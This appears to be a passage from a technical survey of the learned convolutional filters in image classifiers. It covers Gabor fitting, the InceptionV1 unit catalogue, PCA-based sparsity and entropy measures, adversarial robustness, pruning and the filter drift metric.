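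There may also be no perfect pairing. Godfrey and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most of the layers tested. Accuracy was clearly higher when the connecting layer could also mix channels. So many units have a rough counterpart in the other network, but the two networks are not reordered copies of each other.

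Comparing distributions doesn't require pairing filters, so it works for sets of any size. ResNet-50 has far more filters than MobileNetV2, so they can't be paired one to one, but a survey can still compare the share of edge filters in each. In 2017 Aygün and colleagues sorted the 3×3 filters of AlexNet and VGG-16 into ten clusters. The share of filters in each cluster differed between the two designs, but was similar for each design whether it was trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of scene photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper's drift D compares the distributions of the filters' coefficients along each principal component.

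Comparing sets of filters one component at a time can miss differences in how the components combine. Suppose the two components are a horizontal and a vertical edge filter. One set of filters has coefficients (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each component takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in both sets, so its distribution is the same in both, but the edges in the two sets run along opposite diagonals.

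## Cataloguing first-layer and early-layer filters by eye and by formula

Researchers sorted filters by eye long before anyone collected them by the million, usually in a network's first layer, where the weights apply directly to pixels. The best-known example is the first layer of AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The layer has 96 units, each with three 11×11 filters, one for red, one for green and one for blue. A small colour picture can show all three filters at once, with their weights as its red, green and blue values. If the three filters are identical, the picture is grey and the unit responds only to brightness.

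Some of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters show stripes at various angles and spacings, and others show blobs of colour. The network was too large for the memory of one graphics card, so its designers put 48 of the filters on each of two cards and connected each half of the second layer only to the filters on its own card. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that after training, the filters on one card were largely insensitive to colour and those on the other were largely colour-specific, although the design had not assigned colour to either card.

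### Later first layers

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that striped Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up most of the first layer in every vision model they had looked at. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. These filters are untidy in InceptionV1, and Olah and colleagues suspect this is because the training signal reached the early layers poorly. A later version of the network has cleaner first-layer filters, probably because it uses batch normalisation, which makes deep networks easier to train.

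First-layer filters can look noisy even in more modern networks. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet in the usual way and found many fine-grained, irregular patterns among its 64 first-layer units. They trained another ResNet-34 to imitate the predictions of a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so emphasises edges. This second ResNet-34 had smoother filters, which they sorted by eye into single-colour, colour-opponent and Gabor-like types.

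Two measurements support the visual impression. Neighbouring weights were more strongly correlated in the second network, and so were the red, green and blue filters of each unit. But that network classified only 53.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary one, so tidy filters do not indicate a better classifier. The pictures exaggerate some of the noise because Kihara and colleagues used min-max scaling, which hides how small some of the weights are.

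Patch layers are harder to compare with AlexNet. ConvNeXt begins with 4×4 filters that move four pixels at a time, so each filter has 48 weights instead of AlexNet's 363 and can fit at most two pairs of light and dark stripes. AlexNet's filters also move four pixels at a time, but neighbouring positions share seven of their 11 columns, so an edge near the border of one position is well inside another. In a patch layer, each pixel belongs to only one position. An edge that runs between two patches leaves both evenly lit, and an edge filter whose weights add up to zero does not respond to either. Later layers have to detect that edge by comparing the patches. Earlier work found Gabor-like filters in patch layers too, but there they can miss edges that they would detect in AlexNet.

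### Fitting a Gabor function to a filter

Fitting a formula gives the label "Gabor-like" a measurable meaning. The Gabor function in the introduction has five parameters: the angle θ, the stripe spacing λ, the shift ψ, and the envelope's width σ and elongation γ. A fit usually needs three more, an amplitude A and the centre coordinates (x₀, y₀), because learned filters differ in strength and are often off-centre in the grid.

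A computer starts from a guess and adjusts all eight numbers to reduce the squared difference between the function G and the filter's weights w. It can get stuck on a poor solution, such as stripes at the wrong angle, so it helps to try several starting points. A common measure of the remaining error is the root-mean-square (RMS) error, roughly the typical error per weight:

RMS = √( Σ (w(x, y) − G(x, y))² / k² )

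The other common measure is the correlation between the filter and the fitted function, or equivalently their mean-centred cosine. It does not depend on the size of the weights, whereas halving all of a filter's weights also halves the RMS error of its best fit.

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, used correlation to compare learned filters with mathematical functions. They trained a network on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Its first layer had a single 11×11 filter, to imitate the stage of the visual system before the cortex, and its second layer had 64 filters of size 7×7. The single filter developed a centre-surround pattern, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Bertoni and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to the other 64 filters and kept the best 48 fits, which had a mean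 correlation of 0.93.

The angles of these 48 filters were spread fairly evenly. Most had closely spaced stripes, suited to thin boundaries, and a few had wide ones. Bertoni and colleagues also used ψ to separate them into edge-like filters, with a light side and a dark side, and line-like filters, with a central stripe. An edge-like filter looks the same again only after a 360° turn, while a line-like filter needs only 180°.

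The mean of 0.93 covers only the filters that Bertoni and colleagues selected for fitting well. The other 16, a quarter of the layer, included more complicated shapes, and including them would have lowered the average. Without the extra filter at the start of the network, the 7×7 layer contained blobs as well as Gabor-like filters.

In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) fitted a Gabor-like function to every filter in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16 and measured the fit by RMS error. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in every later one. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to an ideal filter produced an error of 0.04. Hadji and Wildes conclude that all three networks learn oriented bandpass filters at every layer. The worst fits were to filters that were flat or had no visible structure.

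These errors are weak evidence for that conclusion, because Hadji and Wildes don't describe rescaling the filters before the fit. Krizhevsky and colleagues initialized AlexNet's weights randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01. A function that was zero everywhere would fit an untrained filter with an RMS error of about 0.01, which is also below 0.02. Small errors in later layers could mean that the filters are Gabor-like or just that their weights are small. The comparison with 6% noise applies only to filters with weights about as large as those of the ideal filter.

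Small filters are also easy to fit. Roughly, p parameters can explain p/n of the variance in n random weights. Eight parameters would explain about 16% of the variance in a random 7×7 filter, a correlation of 0.40, but 89% in a random 3×3 filter, a correlation of 0.94. The rule is exact only for linear parameters, and most Gabor parameters are nonlinear. Even so, a correlation of 0.93 is good evidence of a Gabor shape on a 7×7 grid but very weak evidence on a 3×3 grid.

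On a large grid, a close fit rules out noise, corners, crosses and patterns with stripes in several directions. It can't rule out a Gaussian derivative. When the stripes are much wider than the envelope and their shift puts the zero crossing at the centre, the wave is nearly a straight line across the filter:

exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · sin(2πx / λ) ≈ (2πx / λ) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

The right-hand side is the first Gaussian derivative, apart from a constant factor. With no shift, the same wide stripes give a plain blob. A survey that reports only the number of good Gabor fits may therefore be counting blobs and simple edge filters along with stripes. Reporting λ and σ as well would distinguish these shapes. For example, *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) places Gabor filters with σ of about 0.39λ in front of a network. With no shift, such a filter has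 a central stripe, two flanks about 44% as strong, and almost nothing further out.

### The InceptionV1 catalogue

Beyond the first layer, a filter takes a feature map as input, so its formula no longer describes a pattern in the image. Olah and colleagues went through all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 and grouped them mainly by what they respond to.

They looked at photographs that activated each unit and at a feature visualisation, an image that a computer generates by changing pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. They also examined the weights that connect the unit to the layers before and after it. Some units later received whole articles of their own, while many others got only a few minutes. The layers contain these main families:

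| Layer | Units | Filter sizes | Main families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, colour centre-surround |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency, black and white versus colour |
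| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | object boundaries, curves, spirals, parted fur, early heads |

The two main families account for 85% of the units in conv2d0, according to a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. No family is as dominant in later layers. Line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to a striped patch, make up about 25% of the units in conv2d2 (about 48). By mixed3b, there are more than a dozen families.

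The second layer shows most clearly why these labels can't come from filter shapes. All its filters are 1×1, so each is a single number, yet its units fall into distinct visual families. One family is the complex Gabor, which responds to an edge whichever side is dark. The edge filter in the introduction gives 3 for an edge from dark to light and −3 for the reverse, and ReLU turns the −3 into 0. A second filter with all the signs reversed gives 0 for the first edge and 3 for the second after ReLU, so the two outputs add up to 3 for either edge. First-layer Gabor filters almost always come in such opposite pairs. A complex Gabor has positive weights for both filters in a pair, and usually for several pairs at similar angles.

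In other layers, the weights give stronger support. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out seven kinds of evidence for calling a unit a curve detector. The first four concern responses:

- Images generated to activate the unit contain curves.
- Photographs that activate it strongly contain curves at the expected angle.
- It responds to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
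- When the photographs are rotated, its response fades and the next curve detector takes over.

The other three are based on the weights. A curve detector in mixed3b receives input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a through 5×5 filters. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the filter connecting them form a curve. Units in the next layer combine the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand to match this explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

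A curved row of positive weights indicates a curve detector only because the input channel already responds to small curves. Few families have been through all seven tests, so the label "curve detector" has much better support than most others in the catalogue.

### Rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies

Many families consist of one pattern in several versions. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 that cover different orientations. If they were exact copies at equal intervals, turning the image by 36° would pass each unit's response on to the next unit and leave the set of ten responses otherwise unchanged. Mathematicians call this equivariance. For a transformation g and a layer's response f,

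f(g · x) = g · f(x)

On the left, g rotates the image x. On the right, it moves the responses from one unit to the next.

The number of distinct versions of a pattern depends on its symmetry, because a line looks the same after half a turn and a hatched texture after a quarter turn. Colour-contrast units vary in both angle and hue, and swapping each hue for its opposite has the same effect as turning the unit by 180°. Other colour units have one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, with versions for different hues as deep as the seventh or eighth layer. Circle detectors come in several sizes, and the larger ones are generally in later layers. Mirror-image pairs become common in the middle of the network, where one unit may respond to a dog's snout pointing left and another to a snout pointing right.

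The weights are also approximate copies of one another. For example, high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and the filters that produce them rotate with the preferred direction. A researcher who understands one member of such a family therefore roughly understands the others. The match is not exact because some families lack a member and some units have slightly different connections.

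To test whether these families were more than a chance feature of one network, Olah and colleagues trained another, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. The new network also learned curve, boundary and fur detectors, which is encouraging because the researchers had not specified which patterns it should repeat. But its accuracy was very poor, and the same researchers judged by eye which of its families matched the originals.

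### Where the labels are uncertain

Olah and colleagues call their families of units ad hoc. They believe some are real, but describe many as categories of convenience or ones they have little confidence in. They give no measure of how often two people sorting the same units would agree.

Different names can also hide agreement between studies. A year before the catalogue, Entezari and Bair (2019) tested AlexNet with simple shapes from experiments on monkeys and found units that respond to boundaries between blurred and sharp areas. These may well be the units that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes in InceptionV1. One group was looking for sensitivity to blur and the other was sorting every unit in a layer, and a search for either group's name for the units would miss the other's work.

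Some boundaries between families are also unclear. The first layer has Gabor filters, and the second has complex Gabors and "Gabor-like" units that are less selective for angle. No cut-off between them is stated. The way later layers use a unit can also make its label less clear. For example, they often use the triangle detectors in mixed3a simply as detectors of several edges at once.

Units that fit no named family matter as much as those that do, because a survey that drops them makes the layer look tidier than it is. About 15% of conv2d0, or some ten units, fall outside its two main groups. In mixed3b, many units have no simple description, including some that seem to be developing into detectors for animal body parts but respond to many other things. Bertoni and colleagues' average similarly improved when they set aside 16 filters.

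A fixed list of labels removes some of the observer's freedom, but it may not include what a filter detects. Network Dissection, a method from MIT CSAIL, compares the areas where a unit is active with areas that people have labelled in photographs. In the first layer of an AlexNet-type network, it matched only 13 of 96 units to any concept, even though an overlap of 4% of the combined area was enough. One match was "sky", which a filter covering a few pixels can't recognise. In mixed3b, the closest match for one unit was a cat, but Olah and colleagues think it detects whiskers pointing left, which the list had no suitable word for.

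### Automated and revised catalogues

Automatic methods can start from the units' responses and leave naming until later. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes a method for finding the image properties, such as angle, that explain most of the variation in the responses of a group of units. The method recovered the correct properties for an artificial set of Gabor filters and for the first two layers of InceptionV1.

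Researchers have more recently questioned whether units are the right things to label, because a unit can respond to several unrelated patterns and a pattern can be spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these patterns by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features", each a fixed combination of channels, chosen from a large learned set. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the same five layers. Some of the features responded to curves at angles that no single unit covered. One conv2d1 unit that had not fit any category split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabors. A supposed "double curve" detector split mainly into features for two single curves and a weaker feature for a double curve, which weakened further when Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features.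 These are selected examples, so they don't show how much of the catalogue would change.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) automatically groups features in mixed3b into families according to how they behave when the image is transformed. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) leaves automatic descriptions of the whole network to future work, and nothing published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced the full hand-made catalogue.

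The most far-reaching revision concerns the curve detectors. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a method that allows a feature, called a block, to occupy several dimensions. A single block stayed active for curves at every angle, where Gorton's autoencoder had needed many separate features. Components repeating every 360°, 180° and 120° accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's activity. This activity forms a closed loop, as any smooth response to a full rotation would. The stronger evidence is that one block covers all the angles and that three simple components account for 89% of its variance.

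If Fel and colleagues are right, InceptionV1 represents curve orientation as a continuous range, and the ten curve detectors are samples from it. The number of units in such a family then reflects how finely the network samples the range, and a larger family need not contain more kinds of pattern.

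## Describing 3×3 filters by principal components and finding untrained or redundant ones

CNN Filter DB contains 1.4 billion 3×3 filters, too many to sort by eye, and a close Gabor fit means little on a 3×3 grid. Gavrikov and Keuper instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the differences within a set of filters and doesn't require a list of shapes in advance.

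### From nine weights to nine components

A set of 14 filters is enough to show the procedure. Six have a weight of 1 in every cell, six have −1 in every cell, and the other two are the edge filter from the introduction and its reverse. In each filter the largest absolute weight is already 1, so they need no further scaling. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write each filter as a row of nine numbers. The edge filter becomes (−1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1), and the set becomes a table X with 14 rows and nine columns.
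2. Subtract the average of each column, X̄. Here the averages are all 0.
3. Factor the centred table by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard routine in numerical software: X − X̄ = UΣVᵀ.
4. Read off the results. The rows of Vᵀ are the components v₁ to v₉, nine patterns of unit length at right angles to one another. Σ contains a singular value σᵢ for each component, in decreasing order. Each row of UΣ gives one filter's coefficients, the amounts of each component that it contains.

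The share of the variance that component i explains is

aᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σ₉²)

In the example, the first component is flat and the second is an edge. The squared weights of a flat filter add up to 9 and those of an edge filter to 6, so the 12 flat filters contribute 108 and the two edge filters contribute 12. The first component therefore accounts for 0.9 of the total, the second for 0.1, and the other seven for none.

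Adding the components back together in the right amounts restores any filter f exactly:

f = X̄ + c₁v₁ + … + c₉v₉

The sign of a component is arbitrary, because reversing it and all its coefficients changes nothing.

### The components of trained filters

The average filter of CNN Filter DB is almost flat, with weights between −0.036 and −0.045, so subtracting it from the filters changes them little. The principal components look much the same for most tasks and image types, as they would for any set of smooth filters. When neighbouring weights tend to rise and fall together, the first component is a blob with weights of one sign and the next ones are edges.

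The first component explains much more variance than the others. Gavrikov and Keuper later compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks and found that the first component accounted for 67% of the variance in the ordinary networks' filters. The share of variance each component explains differs considerably between groups, and two components sometimes swap ranks.

GAN discriminators are the clearest exception, as their filters vary about equally along all nine components. Networks trained on fractals are a milder exception, as their filters vary unusually widely along the first component of the full collection, and the later components don't become steadily less important.

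Two networks can share all nine principal components and still have different filters, because the filters combine the components in very different amounts. The drift D measures this difference in amounts.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tracked the coefficients of a ResNet-9 during training on CIFAR-10, saving the network every ten epochs. The coefficients' spread stayed about the same along the main components but shrank along the minor ones, so training this network concentrated the variance mostly by weakening the minor patterns.

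### Four types of coefficient plot

Plotting two coefficients against each other turns each filter into a dot. Gavrikov and Keuper sorted the resulting clouds into four types:

| Type | Appearance | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | a round cloud, bell-shaped in both directions | no significant degeneration, though the filters may be untrained |
| Spikes | dense local clusters | many filters with nearly the same shape |
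| Symbols | several peaks, an off-centre cloud or another irregular form | little variety |
| Point | almost all dots at the centre | most filters close to zero |

The filters of the oversized networks trained on MNIST form a "point". The paper's example of "symbols" is an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images, so a network with plenty of training data can produce this type of plot.

Spikes first appeared in networks for medical images. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?*, traced them to a single design for segmenting brain scans, CompNet. Some of CompNet's layers had filters with only two different weight values, and it has so many convolutions that it dominated the medical group. This had made it seem that medical data might lead to unusual filters.

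### Sparsity and entropy

Plots are hard to compare across thousands of layers, so Gavrikov and Keuper also gave each layer two scores. Sparsity is the share of filters whose nine weights are all close to zero:

S = (filters with every weight between −ε and ε) / (all filters in the layer)

The cutoff ε is a hundredth of the layer's largest absolute weight. If that weight is 0.5, a filter counts as sparse when all its weights are within 0.005 of zero.

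The second score is the entropy of the explained-variance shares, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the components:

H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ

For the 14 example filters, H is 0.9 × 0.046 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14. Raising 10 to the power H gives the number of equally important components that would produce the same entropy:

| Shares of variance | H | 10^H |
|---|---|---|
| One component explains everything | 0 | 1 |
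| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Three equal shares | 0.477 | 3 |
| Nine equal shares | 0.954 | 9 |

The mean entropy across all layers in CNN Filter DB is 0.69, equivalent to about five equal components. It falls from an average of 0.75 (nearly six components) in early layers to 0.5 (about three) in the deepest ones.

Mean sparsity is 0.12, but few layers are close to the mean. In 56.5% of layers, fewer than 1% of filters are sparse. In 9.9% of layers, more than half the filters are sparse, and these layers account for at least 40% of the mean. Average sparsity varies only from 9.9% to 14% with depth and is highest in the last fifth of the network.

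In the most extreme case, a ResNet-50 for chest X-rays, only about 1% of the filters (some 12,900) are not sparse. Gavrikov and Keuper had no access to its training data and could not check how well the model worked.

Both scores depend on the size of the weights as well as the shape of the filters. Gavrikov and Keuper don't rescale the filters before computing the entropy, so a few large filters can outweigh thousands of small ones. If a layer is followed by batch normalisation, multiplying one unit's filters by 1,000 leaves the network's output the same but puts almost all the layer's other filters below the sparsity cutoff. Conversion to ONNX removes this ambiguity when it merges the normalisation into the filters. Rescaling a ReLU network in other ways can still change the scores without changing the output.

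### The randomness threshold

White noise spreads its variance almost evenly over the nine components, so very high entropy suggests an untrained layer. A small layer has lower entropy by chance, because a handful of filters can't vary equally in nine directions. To allow for this, Gavrikov and Keuper generated sets of 2 to about 2 million random filters, a thousand times for each size, and fitted a curve to the lowest entropy at each size. For n filters the threshold is

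T_H(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89(log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

| Filters in the layer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 0.95 |
| 262,144 | 0.95 |

They call a layer random if its entropy is above the threshold. The test detects weights that look like white noise but misses noise that is even slightly smoothed. White noise blurred with the 3×3 blob has an expected entropy of about 0.66, close to the average for trained layers, so an entropy near that average isn't evidence that training has produced useful shapes.

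A trained layer can also look random. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that trained GAN discriminators come close to the threshold because they become "confused" and can no longer distinguish generated images from real ones. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for earlier training, when the discriminator must have distinguished the two well enough to improve the generator. Its weights may instead have stayed close to their starting values.

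No comparable threshold exists for too little variety or too many sparse filters, and Gavrikov and Keuper recommend judging each case separately. For a check on their drift results, they set limits of 0.5 for entropy and 0.14 for sparsity, based on averages in the collection. Since 0.5 is the average entropy of the deepest layers, many ordinary deep layers fall below it.

### Small and large datasets

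Gavrikov and Keuper call most of their 89 networks for small images overparameterised, meaning larger than the task requires, because extra depth brought little or no benefit. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-9 reached 94.8% validation accuracy and ResNet-152 only 93.5%.

The CIFAR networks had more sparse filters than the ImageNet classifiers, especially in deep layers. Entropy fell with depth in both groups, but faster in the CIFAR networks, where it approached zero in some of the deepest layers. These effects were stronger in CIFAR-10 networks than in CIFAR-100 networks. The two datasets have the same number and size of images, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, so the difference suggests that a harder task leads to more varied filters. The comparison with ImageNet is weaker evidence for this because the network designs and training settings also differed.

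### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a task harder without changing the dataset. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each image that cause the network to make mistakes, and the network learns from the altered images. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR, each colour value can usually change by up to 8/255, which is hard to see.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. The robust networks had fewer sparse filters, and the variance of their filters was spread more evenly over the principal components. In the deepest layers of an ordinary WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most filters resembled blurs, while those of its robust counterpart were more varied. The units of robust networks were also closer to orthogonal, meaning that their sets of filters overlapped less.

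These differences shrank as the datasets became harder. On a measure that is 0 for identical coefficient distributions, the gap between robust and ordinary networks was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. This could be because ordinary ImageNet networks have less spare capacity for adversarial training to use. But the ImageNet networks were also smaller, with an average of 2 million 3×3 filters versus about 9 million for CIFAR, and they were less robust.

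The first layer changed differently. In robust CIFAR networks, many of its filters only computed a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values at one pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper think that these filters work as thresholds together with ReLU. For example, if a filter copies a pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, and has a bias of −0.5, a pixel of 0.2 gives 0 after ReLU, and still does if an attacker changes it by 8/255, or about 0.03. Pictures of the activations showed perturbations disappearing from parts of the image, but only for a few examples. The study did not cover the larger first-layer filters of ImageNet networks.

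*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already described thresholding filters in a network where adversarial training made the first layer sparser, leaving only three non-zero filters. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, likewise found that adversarial training gave a small fully connected network sparser weights of lower rank, meaning that fewer independent patterns could describe them. Their result shows that robust networks do not always have less sparse or more varied weights. It does not directly contradict the result for deep CIFAR layers, because their network had no 3×3 filters and they measured whole weight matrices.

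Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, explain why concentrated weights could make a network fragile. If the squared singular values of a layer's weight matrix add up to 9, nine equal values would each be 1, and the layer could not enlarge a perturbation. A single nonzero value would be 3, and an attacker who found the matching direction could triple the perturbation. In their experiments, networks with more concentrated weights were easier to attack, even after adversarial training. Adversarial training might therefore favour varied filters because dominant patterns are easy to exploit, whether or not the network has spare capacity.

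Varied filters alone do not make a network robust, since ordinary ImageNet networks have them and are still easy to fool. Gavrikov and Keuper asked in 2022 whether regularising filters during training could help. In *Group Orthogonalization Regularization For Vision Models Adaptation and Robustness*, Kurtz, Bar and Giryes (2023) found that keeping groups of filters within a layer close to orthogonal during adversarial training improved robustness more than adversarial training alone. In *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023) regularised the filters' spatial frequencies instead, which made the networks rely more on coarse information such as shape. Neither method directly raises the entropy of 3×3 filter shapes.

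### Does low entropy mean that a network is too large?

Gavrikov and Keuper regard sparse and repetitive filters as signs that a network has more filters than it needs and could be pruned (have some of its weights or units removed). This argument is stronger for sparse filters, because a filter whose weights are all near zero usually contributes almost nothing.

The share of inactive units in a network depends heavily on how it was trained. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with two common training algorithms, SGD and Adam, and different amounts of L2 regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero. One version trained with Adam had 71% of its units inactive and one trained with SGD had none, yet both had a test error of 10.5%. Without regularisation, almost no units became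 inactive. Mehta and colleagues argue that a unit that responds to few images rarely receives a useful update, while regularisation pulls its weights towards zero at every step.

Inactive units reveal spare capacity. Mehta and colleagues removed 47% of the units from a CIFAR-100 network, and with them 74% of the convolutional weights, without raising the error. But a network without inactive units is not necessarily the right size, since the two CIFAR-10 versions were equally large.

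Regularisation may also account for some of the sparsity in CNN Filter DB. Gavrikov and Keuper trained their small-image networks using SGD with a weight decay of 0.01. The strongest L2 setting Mehta and colleagues tried with SGD was a fifth of that, and it left 54% of units inactive on CIFAR-10. Other settings differed too, so Mehta and colleagues' percentages can't be applied to Gavrikov and Keuper's networks.

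Low entropy is weaker evidence that a layer is too large. A standard layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has an entropy of 0 if every filter is a multiple of the same blur, but its 262,144 scaling factors can all be different and can combine the channels in complicated ways. One shared blur followed by a pointwise convolution would compute the same output with about a ninth of the weights, but all 512 output channels might still be necessary. Filters of the same shape produce redundant feature maps only if they act on the same input channel, or on channels with similar content.

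Entropy can also be low in a small network. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, measured it in a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, which has far fewer parameters than the usual ResNets. The filters in its last convolutional layer had collapsed into a few repeated patterns. Adding a trainable pointwise convolution after each spatial one lowered the entropy further, although it did not let the network compute anything new. This fits the idea that surplus parameters reduce variety, but the entropy of the last layer rose again when Gavrikov and Keuper widened the added layers.

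Deep layers may also have low entropy because of their position in the network. Many classifiers average each final feature map over the whole image, so the exact location of a response matters little and the last layers may need only blur filters. This would lower entropy in the deep layers of both large and small networks.

Pruning studies confirm that many networks can lose most of their spatial filters. *ExplainFix* (2023) found that 99% of these filters were unnecessary for classifying chest X-rays with a ResNet-50, 95% with a DenseNet-121 and 85% with an EfficientNet-B0. It chose which filters to remove using a saliency score, which estimates each filter's importance to the result. *SPRUNN* (2026) removes filters that are similar to others in the same layer, on the principle that the remaining ones can preserve much the same features. Both studies support the idea that filters are redundant,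 but neither tests whether a layer's entropy predicts how much of it can be removed.

Robust networks tolerate less pruning, as one would expect if they use more of their capacity. *HYDRA* (2020) trained small VGG networks at different levels of sparsity and found that removing weights reduced accuracy more when the training was adversarial. With 75% of the weights removed, accuracy under a strong attack fell to 0.74 of its value in the full network. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) found that robustness requires a considerably larger network than ordinary accuracy does, and that a small network trained from scratch could not be both robust and accurate.

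## Measuring differences between tasks, datasets, depths and training runs

Gavrikov and Keuper reduced the difference between two sets of filters to a single number, the drift D. In 2022 they used it to compare filters by training run, task, image type, depth and architecture, and concluded that pre-training can succeed on any dataset that is large and varied enough. Pre-training is the first round of training, on general data, before fine-tuning for a particular task.

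### Calculating the drift

To compare two sets of filters, Gavrikov and Keuper divide each filter by its largest absolute weight and calculate its coefficients on a common set of nine components. For each component, they split the range of coefficients into 70 equal bins and record the share of each set's filters in every bin. If these shares are P(x) and Q(x) for bin x, the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

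KL(P, Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Identical histograms give 0. No term can be negative, so a surplus in one bin can't cancel a shortage in another. D is the average divergence over the components, weighted by the share of variance aᵢ that each one explains:

D = Σ aᵢ · KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

A small case with two components and three bins (low, middle and high coefficients) shows the arithmetic:

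| Component | Share of variance | Set P | Set Q | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.196 |

For component 1, the low bin adds nothing because both shares are 0.25. The middle bin adds (0.50 − 0.25) · ln 2 = 0.173, and the high bin adds (0.25 − 0.50) · ln 0.5, which is also 0.173, for a total of 0.347 after rounding. The drift is 0.8 × 0.347 + 0.2 × 0.196 = 0.317.

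The weighting makes D mostly a measure of the first component. Across all pairs of networks in the collection, the average divergence, apparently before weighting, was 0.90 on the first component, 0.78 on the sixth, 0.69 on the third and 0.58 on the second. The sixth had the most extreme outliers, but it has little effect on D. If the first component explains 67% of the variance, as in the ordinary networks of the robustness study, the second to sixth together explain at most the remaining 33%. The sixth explains no more than any of the other four, so it can explain at most 6.6%.

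### Repeated training runs

When Gavrikov and Keuper retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, D stayed below 0.00053 for ResNet-9 and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2. They suspect that the shortcuts in ResNets make training more likely to reach similar solutions, while other designs can reach many different ones. But MobileNetV2 has shortcuts too, and sample size is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. A MobileNetV2 has about a hundredth as many 3×3 filters as a ResNet-9, and small samples produce uneven histograms by chance.

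Banks use the same divergence, under the name population stability index, to check whether their current borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, describe how it behaves when nothing has changed. For n borrowers in B categories, n times the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so chance alone produces an average index of (B − 1)/n. When both sets are samples, of sizes n and m, the average becomes

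(B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

The same average applies to D, because its weights add up to 1. With 70 bins, this gives:

| Network | 3×3 filters per run | Average D by chance | Reported upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 729,280 | 0.0002 | 0.00053 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7,232 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

The highest value among several pairs of runs should be somewhat above the average, so chance could account for nearly all of the MobileNetV2 figure. This estimate is rough because it treats filters as independent and assumes that every bin is well filled, and neither assumption is quite true. Still, these results are only weak evidence that MobileNetV2 is less reproducible than ResNet-9.

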